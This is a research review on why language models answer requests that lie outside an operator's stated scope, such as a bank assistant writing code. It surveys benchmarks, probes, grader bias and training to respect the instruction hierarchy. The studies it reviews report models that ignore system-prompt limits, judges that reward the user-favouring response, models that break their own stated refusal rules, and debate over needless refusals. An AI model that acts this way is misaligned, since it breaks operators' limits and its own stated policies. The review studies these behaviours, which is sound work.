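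Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no significant fall in overall accuracy. Kumar credits Anthropic's alignment training, but comparing finished models can't isolate one cause. The protection was incomplete. Sonnet's score on asking for clarification fell by 20 points when the suffix came with a threat, but its score did not fall on the questions that tested whether it could recognise missing information. It kept abstaining on those after being explicitly told not to, which a model guided only by the wording of its prompt would not have done.

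## Do models notice that a request is out of scope?

When the bank's assistant writes the Python function, it may not have recognised that sorting dates falls outside banking, or it may have recognised this and written the function anyway. The customer gets the same code either way. The difference matters to the operator because stating the limit more clearly might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

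Asking models directly whether a request is in scope can help distinguish the two explanations. If models miss the limit, they should misjudge scope, and the out-of-scope requests they answer should mostly be ones they misjudged. If they recognise the limit but don't apply it, they should judge scope well but still answer out-of-scope requests, about as often when they judged the scope correctly as when they didn't.

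A model might also be able to judge scope when asked, yet not do so while answering. In most of the experiments below, the model is asked about scope in one conversation and given the request in another, so the results show whether it can recognise that a request is out of scope but not whether it did so when it answered.

### True facts about the wrong year

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives models text that is true but doesn't apply to the question. One of its 959 questions asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. The supplied text gives the rate for January 1, 1998, $5.15. The options include both figures, two other wages and "Insufficient information".

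The experiment tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each only on questions it had answered correctly without any accompanying text. When the prompt included the out-of-scope text, the models switched to the text's wrong answer 29% of the time on average. OLMo-2-13B switched on 73% of its questions, and the other five switched on between 16% and 26%.

For 200 of the questions, the researchers used separate requests to ask the models whether the text referred to the same entity, time and place as the question. The out-of-scope text stated its scope, but the models correctly judged it "not applicable" in only 62.42% of cases. When the text had the right scope and the right answer, they judged it applicable every time. The table compares these judgements with what the models did.

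| Model | Judged the text inapplicable (%) | Chose its wrong answer despite that judgement | Abstained when told to use only applicable text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 4 of 58 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 10 of 91 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.5 | 5 of 50 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 6 of 32 | 93.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97.0 | 13 of 99 | 92.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.0 | 38 of 61 | 28.7 |

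Recognizing that the text was inapplicable clearly mattered. On average, models chose the wrong answer on 66% of the questions where they had judged the text applicable and on 20% of those where they had judged it inapplicable. But they judged it inapplicable much more often. Of the 154 wrong switches in this sample, 76 involved text that the same model had judged inapplicable, 74 involved text it had judged applicable, and 4 involved text it couldn't decide about. On these counts, models failed to notice that the text was inapplicable in about half of the wrong switches and noticed but used it anyway in the other half. OLMo-2-13B alone accounts for half of the 76 switches where the model had judged the text inapplicable.

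The last column comes from a different prompt. The original prompt didn't explain how to use the text, so a model that answered from memory broke no instruction. The new one told the models to answer only from text that applied to the exact question, and otherwise to choose "Insufficient information". Abstention rose from 12% to 78%, and the share of wrong switches fell from 29% to 15%. Without OLMo-2-13B, that share fell from 21% to 6%. But accuracy with the right text also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

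This experiment also casts doubt on the 62% figure. Llama-3.1-8B judged the out-of-scope text inapplicable in only a third of cases, yet under the new instruction it abstained 94% of the time. It still answered 93% of questions correctly when the text was the right one, so it wasn't abstaining on everything. When Wang and colleagues attached the same wrong answer to the right year or place, Llama chose it 66% of the time, compared with 2% when the scope didn't match, so it wasn't just reacting to a figure that contradicted its memory. The model could therefore distinguish matching from mismatched scope, even though its answers to the direct question suggested otherwise. In some of the 74 switches that look like missed recognition, the model probably could have checked the scope but had no instruction that made it do so.

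### What a probe can find

Researchers can also look for recognition inside a model. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some property of the question from the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained probes on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The questions came from SelfAware, a collection in which some questions have no determinate answer. Wagner compared how well those questions could be separated from the rest using the hidden state just before the answer and using the model's confidence (the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer). Each signal was scored by AUROC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of questions, one with a determinate answer and one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

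Confidence predicted whether an answer was correct, with scores between 0.64 and 0.84, but only weakly predicted whether the question was answerable (0.54 to 0.67). The hidden state predicted answerability almost perfectly, at 0.97 to 0.99. It also predicted correctness, at up to 0.88, so the two signals overlap.

The near-perfect scores are due in large part to the test. SelfAware's two kinds of question come from different sources, so a classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the experiment on real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. On these, the word-only classifier scored 0.59, confidence 0.50 to 0.58, and the probe 0.69 to 0.73. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.43 to 0.67. The hidden states held somewhat more information than the models' replies revealed, but not much more.

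Wagner then told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model had previously challenged none of the false premises, but now it challenged 74% of them, along with 57% of the sound questions. That is a d′ of only about 0.5, so the model objected much more often but distinguished poorly between the two kinds of question. When Wagner used the probe to decide which questions came with the instruction, the rates were 42% and 14%, for a d′ of about 0.9. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges that hit a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. The test had only 120 questions of each kind, but it suggests that the model held useful information that the instruction alone didn't bring out.

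A probe cannot show that a model uses a signal, because the probe is a separate classifier and may detect a signal that the model's later computation doesn't depend on. To learn whether the signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Wagner didn't do this, but earlier work did.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B questions about a passage and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. They averaged the models' hidden states for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference to the hidden state on new questions, the models abstained in 96% of cases. Removing the same component made the models more likely to answer, even when the passage was insufficient.

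This is good evidence that something in the hidden state drives abstention, but weaker evidence that the model recognises when a question is unanswerable. Lavi and colleagues picked from many candidates the direction that most raised the probability of the word "unanswerable", so it may reflect the decision to say that word more than any judgement about the passage. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found similar directions in small models for ambiguous questions and for questions about invented entities. Adding these directions could also make a model abstain on questions it should have answered, as expected when the same direction is added for every question.

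Researchers can test whether a reasoning model has noticed that it should decline by interrupting its reasoning and demanding an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open models mathematics problems with a flaw, such as a missing condition, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. On one test set, abstention ranged from 17% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers stopped the model partway and demanded an answer, it correctly abstained at some point in more than half of the cases where it had run out of tokens, and in a smaller share of those where it had invented an answer.

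The title slightly overstates the evidence, because a model interrupted many times has many chances to say "I don't know". The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and many gave the right reason, but by asking, the researchers revealed that there was a flaw to find. Still, the interrupted replies are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models never noticed anything wrong, and they are consistent with what Tsvilodub and colleagues saw in newer reasoning models.

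### Characters that know too much

Role-play makes it easier to tell whether a modelfails to notice that a question is out of scope or notices and answers anyway. A model playing a bank teller in 1925 almost certainly has information about contactless cards, so a researcher can ask the model whether the teller would know of them, and then see whether it still talks about them in the role.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 characters in *CHARM*. For example, they asked a model playing Shakespeare whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in a television drama. In a separate run, they asked who had taught Harmon to play chess, offering four possible answers and the option "I cannot answer that question". Here are the results in percent.

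| Model | Abstained | Answered without recognising the limit | Answered despite recognising it | Said the character would not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 8.9 | 72.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 50.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.4 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 94.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.5 | 10.5 | 52.0 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.1 | 21.5 | 37.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 62.6 |

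Depending on the model, between 61% and 94% of the failures followed a correct judgement about the character. The last column is weaker evidence for the second explanation than it seems, because the right answer to every question about what the character knew was "no". A model that always said "no" would have scored 100%.

The instructions may also have caused some of the failures. Han and colleagues told the models to select the correct answer and also to choose what the character would most likely say. They allowed the models to abstain but didn't require it. The first two instructions conflict on a quiz question about Harmon, but much less on a question about what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but answered anyway on only 4.5% of questions about modern inventions, compared with 87.8% of those about people from outside the character's world.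 It answered all 643 questions about people it had said the character didn't know.

Han and colleagues attribute much of this to facts that the models have learned and fail to suppress. This explanation fits GPT-5.5, which gave the true answer to 519 of the 643 questions, but not GPT-4o, which gave the true answer in only about a tenth of the corresponding cases and chose a wrong answer in the rest.

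The most informative result comes from a small follow-up with GPT-4o. Abstention rose from 10.4% to 80.6% when the researchers first asked whether the character knew the person, then asked the factual question in the same conversation. They warn that the model may have declined only to stay consistent with its earlier "no". Even so, GPT-4o could already judge whether the character knew the person, but that judgement had little effect on its answers until it was written into the conversation.

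Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, let models reply freely. In one scene, a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model is given the Spanish sentence and a list of the character's languages. Each scene has a twin whose secret involves a different object and place. Zhang subtracted the share of replies that mentioned the twin's secret from the share that mentioned the scene's own, so that lucky guesses cancelled out.

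Across 11 open models, this leak averaged 66.7 percentage points for foreign speech and 72.2 for English speech marked inaudible in the data. When asked separately whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models were right in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes that the models judged correctly, the leak was still 68.4 points, so recognizing the limit made no visible difference to it. In a single reply, one model insisted that it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot.

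A second study also covered hidden actions and private messages. It included events the character could perceive, so a model could not score well by always answering "no". Among correctly judged cases, the leak was 60.7 points, the same as the overall average.

Some models did misread the scenes. GLM-4.7-Flash wrongly judged in every scene that the character understood the foreign speech. Phi-4 interpreted the inaudible mark correctly in only 34% of scenes, and Nemotron-3-Nano in only 54%.

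Zhang's main prompts didn't tell the models to withhold any information. When Zhang added an instruction to respect the character's visible knowledge limits, the leak for foreign speech fell from 46 to 23 points in Gemma-4-31B and from 50 to 23 in Qwen3.8-27B. In Qwen3.5-9B it stayed at about 84.

Formatting had an even larger effect. With one prompt format, Gemma-4-31B never revealed speech that its character couldn't hear. Zhang then changed only the layout of the scene data, and the leak rose to 62 points, or 96 on a fresh set of scenes. Changing the character's description raised Qwen3.8-27B's leak from 9 points to 68. Gemma judged the limit correctly in most scenes under both studies' formats, so misreading can't explain why an unrelated change in layout affected whether it applied the limit.

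Newer proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point in the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 leaked at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when the data only listed the character's languages, but only 3 with high reasoning effort. Combined format changes raised leakage from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the other four models stayed at or below 1. The best current models mostly avoid this failure in short scenes with one secret.

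The largest test of what characters could know does not separate the two failures. In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels, each for a character at a particular point in the story. The character could answer 2,442 of them and should decline the other 1,944. Given only a character profile, GPT-5 mini correctly answered 36.4% of the first group and declined 38.2% of the second. Adding retrieved passages from the novel raised correct answers to 63.8% but cut refusals to 10.0%.

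Tang and colleagues' own system labels each fact with the characters who could know it and retrieves only the permitted ones. It answered 68.1% of questions correctly and refused 81.2% of those it should have declined, compared with 55.0% and 49.8% without the restriction. Part of the gain is built into the test, because the same kind of label determines which questions the character should decline. The system also withholds the fact, so the model doesn't have to recognise the limit or apply it. Tang and colleagues never asked the model separately what the character could know, so a wrong answer could come from failing to do either.

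### How much each explanation covers

When models play characters, most of the failures researchers have measured are cases where the model recognises a limit but doesn't apply it. Zhang's results are the best evidence, because the leak was just as large where the models had judged the limit correctly. For out-of-scope text, the counts in *MISLEADQA* split evenly between failing to recognise the limit and failing to apply it, but Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour suggests that missed recognition accounts for less than half. Missed recognition probably explains a larger share of the failures on false premises, where even a probe found only a moderate signal.

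"Failure to apply" could mean that a model noticed the limit and answered anyway, or that it never made a judgement it was capable of making. The follow-up with GPT-4o and the effect of telling models to use only applicable text both fit the second reading better. The reasoning model that wrote down the flaw in a problem and then carried on fits the first.

None of these experiments restricted a model to a particular purpose, as the bank's prompt does. Llama-3.3 70B refused far fewer off-topic questions after Lei and colleagues disguised them. The model may have failed to recognise the questions as off-topic, or it may have answered because the disguises also pressed it not to decline. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ask the model whether each request is about banking, including some in-scope requests so that "no" isn't always correct, and compare its judgements with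 how it handles the same requests as the bank's assistant.

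## What happens when training penalises broken guidelines

Whether a model acts on a limit it can recognise depends partly on which responses were rewarded during training. Developers often grade responses against guidelines, and penalising broken guidelines could make a model either better or worse at declining when told to. When a user asks the bank's assistant for a Python function, the assistant can't follow both the bank's instruction and the user's. A grader that treats the bank's limit as the guideline will penalise the assistant for writing the function, but one that treats the user's request as the guideline will penalise it for replying with the fixed sentence.

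### A grader with two guidelines

Suppose, in a hypothetical training run, that a share w of gradings enforce the bank's limit, giving 1 point to the fixed sentence and 0 to the function. The rest reward fulfilling the request and do the reverse. Declining then scores w on average and answering scores 1 − w, so declining scores higher only when w is above one half. At w = 0.4, training strengthens the habit of answering, even though four in ten gradings correctly penalise it.

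If the model declines with probability q, its average reward is

qw + (1 − q)(1 − w),

which changes at a constant rate of 2w − 1 as q rises. The best policy is therefore always at one extreme. A grader that enforces the limit 60% of the time doesn't teach the model to decline 60% of the time. It favours declining every such request.

The size of the penalties also matters. If a model loses L points for breaking the limit and U points for leaving a request unfulfilled, declining gives the better expected score when w is above U / (L + U). Making L three times U, instead of equal to it, lowers this threshold from one half to one quarter. But a model that can't tell Python requests from banking questions might then start declining both.

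*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a real example of this reversal, though with risky requests rather than out-of-scope ones. One reward scheme gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, so refusing is always better by 1.5 points. A second scheme gives −0.2 for refusing the same request and 0.5 for answering it, plus a term for matching a reference solution, so refusing is worse by at least 0.7 points.

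### Judges that side with the user

Developers often use another model as the grader, and many of these judges seem to treat the user's request as the guideline. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judge models rank responses by how closely they follow instructions. Fifty of the instructions came from an earlier test in which the system prompt and the user's request often conflict. In one, the system prompt specifies three bullet points marked with asterisks, but the user asks for five marked with dashes. The better response follows the system prompt.

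The researchers scored each judge with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the judge ranks every pair of responses correctly, about 0 when it ranks them at random, and −1 when it ranks every pair backwards. Of the 16 judges they report for these instructions, 14 scored below zero. For some of the scores, the last column shows the approximate share of pairs ranked correctly, calculated as (1 + τ)/2, which ignores ties.

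| Judge | τ on conflicting instructions | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.211 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.161 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.397 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.474 | 26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.489 | 26 |
| GLM-4.6 | −0.568 | 22 |

Suppose a developer used GLM-4.6 to choose the preferred response for preference training. On conflicts like these, GLM-4.6 would pick the worse response in nearly four pairs out of five, which corresponds to a w of about 0.22 in the illustration. Training would then make that kind of response more likely. The developer would believe the training rewarded instruction following, but the model being trained would learn to put the user's instructions above the operator's.

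The printed explanations suggest that some judges identified the conflict but resolved it the wrong way. In the bullet-point example, Gemini-3-Flash wrote that one response followed the system prompt perfectly, but chose the other as more useful to the user. In another example, GLM-4.6 wrote that the user's latest and more specific instruction should normally come first. Even GPT-5-mini, which had the highest score, chose the response that followed the user in both printed examples.

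These conflicts are about formatting, and none of the printed ones calls for a refusal, so a judge might treat a polite fixed sentence differently from the wrong kind of bullet point. Fifty instructions is a small sample, though a result this consistent across 14 judges is unlikely to be due to chance.

Giving the judge a checklist might help. Across all the instructions with system prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2's τ rose from 0.208 when it compared whole responses to 0.415 when it checked a list of constraints, and GLM-4.6's rose from 0.189 to 0.409. But people had revised those lists, and in the conflicts printed as examples, the lists contained only the system prompt's constraints, so the judge no longer had to decide which instruction took priority. A bank's developers could do the same by listing the fixed sentence as the required response to anything outside banking.

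A penalty designed for another purpose could also discourage a model from declining when it has been told to. To stop models from refusing harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses the Skywork model from the table to reward helpful answers and GPT-5-mini to detect refusals. GPT-5-mini is told to judge only whether the response is a refusal, not whether an operator asked for one. That is reasonable for ordinary harmless prompts. But if the same check were applied to the bank's assistant, it would penalise the model for correctly declining the request for a Python function, because that request is harmless too.

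### Which side released models take

Developers may correct for a judge's bias, so the judge results don't show how finished models behave. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, such as whether to reply in English or French. The models obeyed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, although they followed a single instruction about 75% to 91% of the time.

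Newer models vary widely. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format, wording and style. They measured how often a model followed an instruction in the system prompt when the user's message contradicted it, and how often it followed the first instruction when both were in the user's message. The difference between the two rates measures how much authority an instruction gains from being in the system prompt.

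Three of the eight models followed an instruction more often when it was in the system prompt, by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, 20 for gpt-oss-20b and 19 for Gemma-4-E4B. Three others followed it less often there, by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 26 for another Llama model and 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining two showed almost no difference. All eight followed more than 94% of instructions that didn't conflict with another instruction, so the failures were not due to a lack of ability.

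Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts with the user. A probe of its hidden state just before the reply predicted which instruction it would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for a classifier that saw only the type and wording of the conflict. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues altered the hidden state during generation, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict, so the model's preference for the user can be partly changed from inside the model. But because the probe predicts only which instruction the model will follow, it doesn't show that the model represents the system prompt as the one it should follow.

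Models seem to follow limits on topic more easily than many other rules. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. They kept to a permitted topic 97.1% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time.

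The 97.1% figure is the closest of these to the bank's case, and is far higher than most models' refusal rates on the disguised questions in *OffTopicEval*. But the two tests differ in their models, requests and scoring. *IH-BENCHMARK* passes any response that doesn't fulfil the off-topic request, even if the model never refuses. In conflicts about topic, its judge classed 74% of responses as refusals and passed another 17% that didn't do what the user asked.

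The benchmark also states its rules at three levels of strictness. The first gives the rule alone. The second adds clauses such as an order to ignore attempts to override it. The third, like the bank's prompt, also gives the model a scripted refusal. The table shows the percentage of tests that models passed when the user directly asked them to break the rule.

| Model | Rule alone | Stronger wording | Scripted refusal |
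|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 32 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8 | 96.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

At the third level, a model passes only if it keeps the rule and gives the prescribed refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 could therefore have fallen from 88.6% to 41.1% because it declined in its own words, not because it broke the rule more often. In training, a program that looked only for the bank's fixed sentence would likewise score a differently worded refusal no higher than the Python function.

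### Training on the operator's side

When the grader always enforces the higher-ranking instruction, w is 1, and several experiments show that this training works. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning. Each task pairs a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a program that checks only whether the model followed that instruction. Another model writes a lower-ranking message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revises it after seeing which attempts succeed. GPT-5-Mini therefore can't earn reward by breaking the rule to obey the message.

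Compliance rose from 84% to 95% in conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and from 83% to 95% in conflicts between the developer and the user. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions separately, below its own system message, so the second result is the relevant one for a bank building on OpenAI's models.

A model could pass many such tasks by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore included requests that look forbidden but aren't, such as a request for a password that the prompt says is not confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. The trained model's score on similar requests rose from 0.79 to 1.00. Its score on a separate test of unneeded refusals barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) guards against the same shortcut by making only half of the user prompts conflict with the system prompt.

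The training slightly reduced the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in a comparison of chat responses, from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of users' style preferences, from 0.46 to 0.40. A developer who then chose between versions of the model by user preference could undo some of the gain from training. The published list of tasks covers things like format, secrets and banned words, but no task restricts the model to a particular subject.

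Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, built preference pairs from conflicts that were mostly not attacks. Their software splits a prompt into separate instructions and uses a model to find contradictions. It then picks the set of compatible instructions with the greatest total weight. An instruction's weight is

B^(K − A),

where A is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for tools and documents, K is the number of levels, and B is large enough that no number of lower-ranking instructions can outweigh a higher-ranking one. The preferred response follows the chosen set, and the rejected one follows an instruction that the software overruled.

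The researchers trained two small models on 43,380 examples. These are the results on rule following, in percent:

| Model and training | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns | No rival instruction, one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 33.5 | 26.6 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 61.6 | 27.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct preference optimization | 47.6 | 36.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 13.8 | 20.3 | 79.6 |
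| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 22.9 | 16.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct preference optimization | 41.9 | 38.7 | 76.3 |

Direct preference optimization tripled Llama's score on single-turn conflicts with little harm to its ordinary instruction following, but the model still failed more than half the time. Supervised training badly damaged Llama's ability to follow even a single instruction. A third method, which Yang and colleagues designed, changed the single-turn conflict scores by two points or less.

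This approach may be harder to apply to the bank's limit. A request for plain text obviously contradicts an order to reply in JSON, a structured data format, but the software has to identify Python as outside banking before it can detect that a request for a Python function contradicts "answer only banking questions". If it misses the contradiction, it will keep both instructions, and a response that writes the function could become the preferred one.

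Training a model on one kind of conflict between instructions can carry over to quite different kinds. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) used 9,544 artificial examples in which the system prompt and the user's message each contain an instruction to transform the other's text. In one example, the system prompt contains an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message contains an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The preferred response puts the tags around the user's request without carrying it out.

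None of the preferred responses declines anything, yet the models became better at resisting lower-ranking instructions in four other tests, including *IH-BENCHMARK*. The ratio of performance with a conflict to performance without one rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. In a few cases it exceeded 100%, meaning that the model did better when there was a conflict. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that developers should mix in examples without conflicts. The gains are averages over many kinds of conflict, so they don't show how much better the models became at keeping to a topic.

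### Specifications that count refusal as a cost

Some developers grade responses against a written specification of how a model should behave. If the specification covers helpfulness as well as safety, an unneeded refusal also breaks a guideline.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, used a specification with chapters on safety, ethics and helpfulness, divided into eight sections. The model they trained, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote its own practice tasks and marking criteria from this document, then graded its own responses. In reinforcement learning, the reward was

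(share of task criteria met) × (share of specification sections satisfied).

If a response meets every task criterion but the judge finds that it refused needlessly and so failed one section on helpfulness, its reward falls from 1 to 7/8. The supervised version was stricter, since the researchers trained only on responses that satisfied every section.

Including the helpfulness chapter preserved the model's performance on harmless tasks. The original model scored 76.6 on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test of models that use software tools. Training with the full specification left this score almost unchanged, at 76.7, and lowered the score for carrying out harmful tasks from 22.6 to 14.8. When Zhang and colleagues removed the helpfulness chapter, harmful behaviour fell further, but the score on harmless tasks dropped to 66.8. The specification also guided the responses used for training,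 so removing the chapter changed the examples as well as the standard. The experiment tested safety, and didn't test whether models follow an operator's limit.

The risk of a penalty for the bank's fixed sentence depends largely on whether the specification treats that sentence as needless. If a judge assumed that the bank would welcome help with general coding, as the software company in Anthropic's example would, the judge would penalise the response the bank had asked for.

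Judges can also read a specification too literally. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) audited 16 models against specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One OpenAI guideline told the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Another guideline called for refusals of about one sentence, and Claude models scored poorly because many of their refusals were longer. If a developer used these scores as rewards, training would discourage useful emergency instructions and penalise some correct refusals for their length.

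### The untested causal claim

No published experiment appears to vary the penalty for breaking an operator's limit and then measure how often the model declines out-of-scope requests. Han's experiment on under-answering measured length instead of refusal. Whether guideline penalties cause or prevent inapplicable answers is therefore untested, though the training experiments above make prevention plausible when the grader enforces the right instruction.

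*Abstain-R1* comes closest, because it varied the penalty for abstaining on a question that had an answer. With no penalty, the model was best at abstaining on unanswerable questions, but it also refused many more answerable ones, and its accuracy on them fell sharply. A penalty of half a point reduced both problems, and a penalty of one point reduced them further while the model still did well on unanswerable questions. The penalty for abstaining therefore affects how often a model abstains, at least when the flaw is in the question itself, which it isn't in the bank's case.

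In a direct test, researchers would train several copies of one model on the same conversations with the bank's assistant, changing only the share of gradings that enforce the limit, then measure d′ and c on new banking questions and new out-of-scope requests. If the illustration is right, the copies should decline out-of-scope requests only when that share is above about one half. The change in d′ would show whether they had learned to apply the limit or had just become more reluctant to answer.

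## What models say they will refuse and what they refuse

Operators rarely know how a developer graded a model's responses in training, but they can ask the model what it will refuse. The bank could ask its assistant whether it writes code for customers and take a "no" as a sign that the limit works. That "no" is a stated refusal, while a realised refusal occurs when a customer asks for code and the model declines.

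Five studies from 2026 compare what models say or recognise with what they do. All five used harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse whoever the operator is, so their rates don't measure how often a model breaks a limit like the bank's. The studies are still the best available evidence on whether a model describes its own refusals accurately.

### An audit of self-stated rules

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025 against rules the models had stated themselves. For each of 45 categories of harm, such as copyright infringement, Mittal gave each model the category's name and asked what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and how it would state its policy in one sentence.

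DeepSeek-V3.1 then sorted the rules into types. A rule is absolute if the model says it refuses every request in the category. It is conditional if the model names exceptions, such as an educational purpose, and adaptive if framing, such as a fictional setting, also matters. Some replies gave no testable rule. When asked about hate speech, for example, o4-mini replied only that it couldn't share that.

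Finally, each model received requests from the category in a fresh conversation that didn't mention its rule. Most of the requests came from SORRY-Bench, which has 450 harmful prompts, ten per category, and 9,000 reworded versions of them. The consistency score is the share of scored requests on which the model's behavior matched its rule, averaged over the categories with a testable rule.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | No testable rule | Consistency | Refused, original wording (%) | Refused, reworded (%) |
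|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 | 56 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 | 66 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 | 67 | 23 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 | 94 | 75 |

The scores are a crude measure of whether a model keeps its own rules. Mittal assumes that no SORRY-Bench request meets any of the stated exceptions, so all three types of rule always predict refusal, and the score is close to a plain refusal rate. o4-mini scores well partly because it refuses so much. It also refused every prompt from OR-Bench, which the paper describes as a set of harmless requests that look toxic. Some of its refusals came from Microsoft's content filter, which blocked the request before it reached the model.

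Reworded prompts outnumber the originals by 20 to 1, so they dominate most of the scores. Some are in dialect, some contain misspellings and some are in Chinese. A model that answers one of these may not have recognised the request as harmful. The refusal phrases printed in the paper are all in English, so the keyword check could have missed refusals in other languages.

GPT-4.1's score of 0.545 is nevertheless far above its 23% refusal rate on reworded prompts. The printed counts suggest that adaptive rules were tested only on the original prompts. GPT-4.1's 32 adaptive rules have an average score of 0.636 and about 110 violations in total, which fits ten requests per category, whereas one of its absolute rules was tested on 207 requests. On absolute rules alone, GPT-4.1 scored 0.324, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.264 and Llama 0.214, so most of GPT-4.1's lead seems to come from the easier test of its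 adaptive rules. o4-mini still scored 0.777 on absolute rules.

A gap remains even without the rewordings. Llama answered 44% of the 450 original prompts, or about 198. Even if it answered all 90 prompts in the nine categories where its rule had exceptions, it must have answered about 108 of the 360 that its absolute rules covered. So it broke those rules at least 30% of the time on plainly worded requests.

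The sorting of the rules is less reliable for o4-mini than for the other models. Mittal calls DeepSeek-V3.1 an external judge, although it is one of the four models under test. GPT-4o, as a second judge, agreed with DeepSeek on 86.7% of the 180 rules, but on only 27 of o4-mini's 45. It found no testable rule in 13 cases that DeepSeek had labeled absolute. Even with DeepSeek's labels, o4-mini's score falls to 0.568 after a penalty for the 29% of categories without a testable rule.

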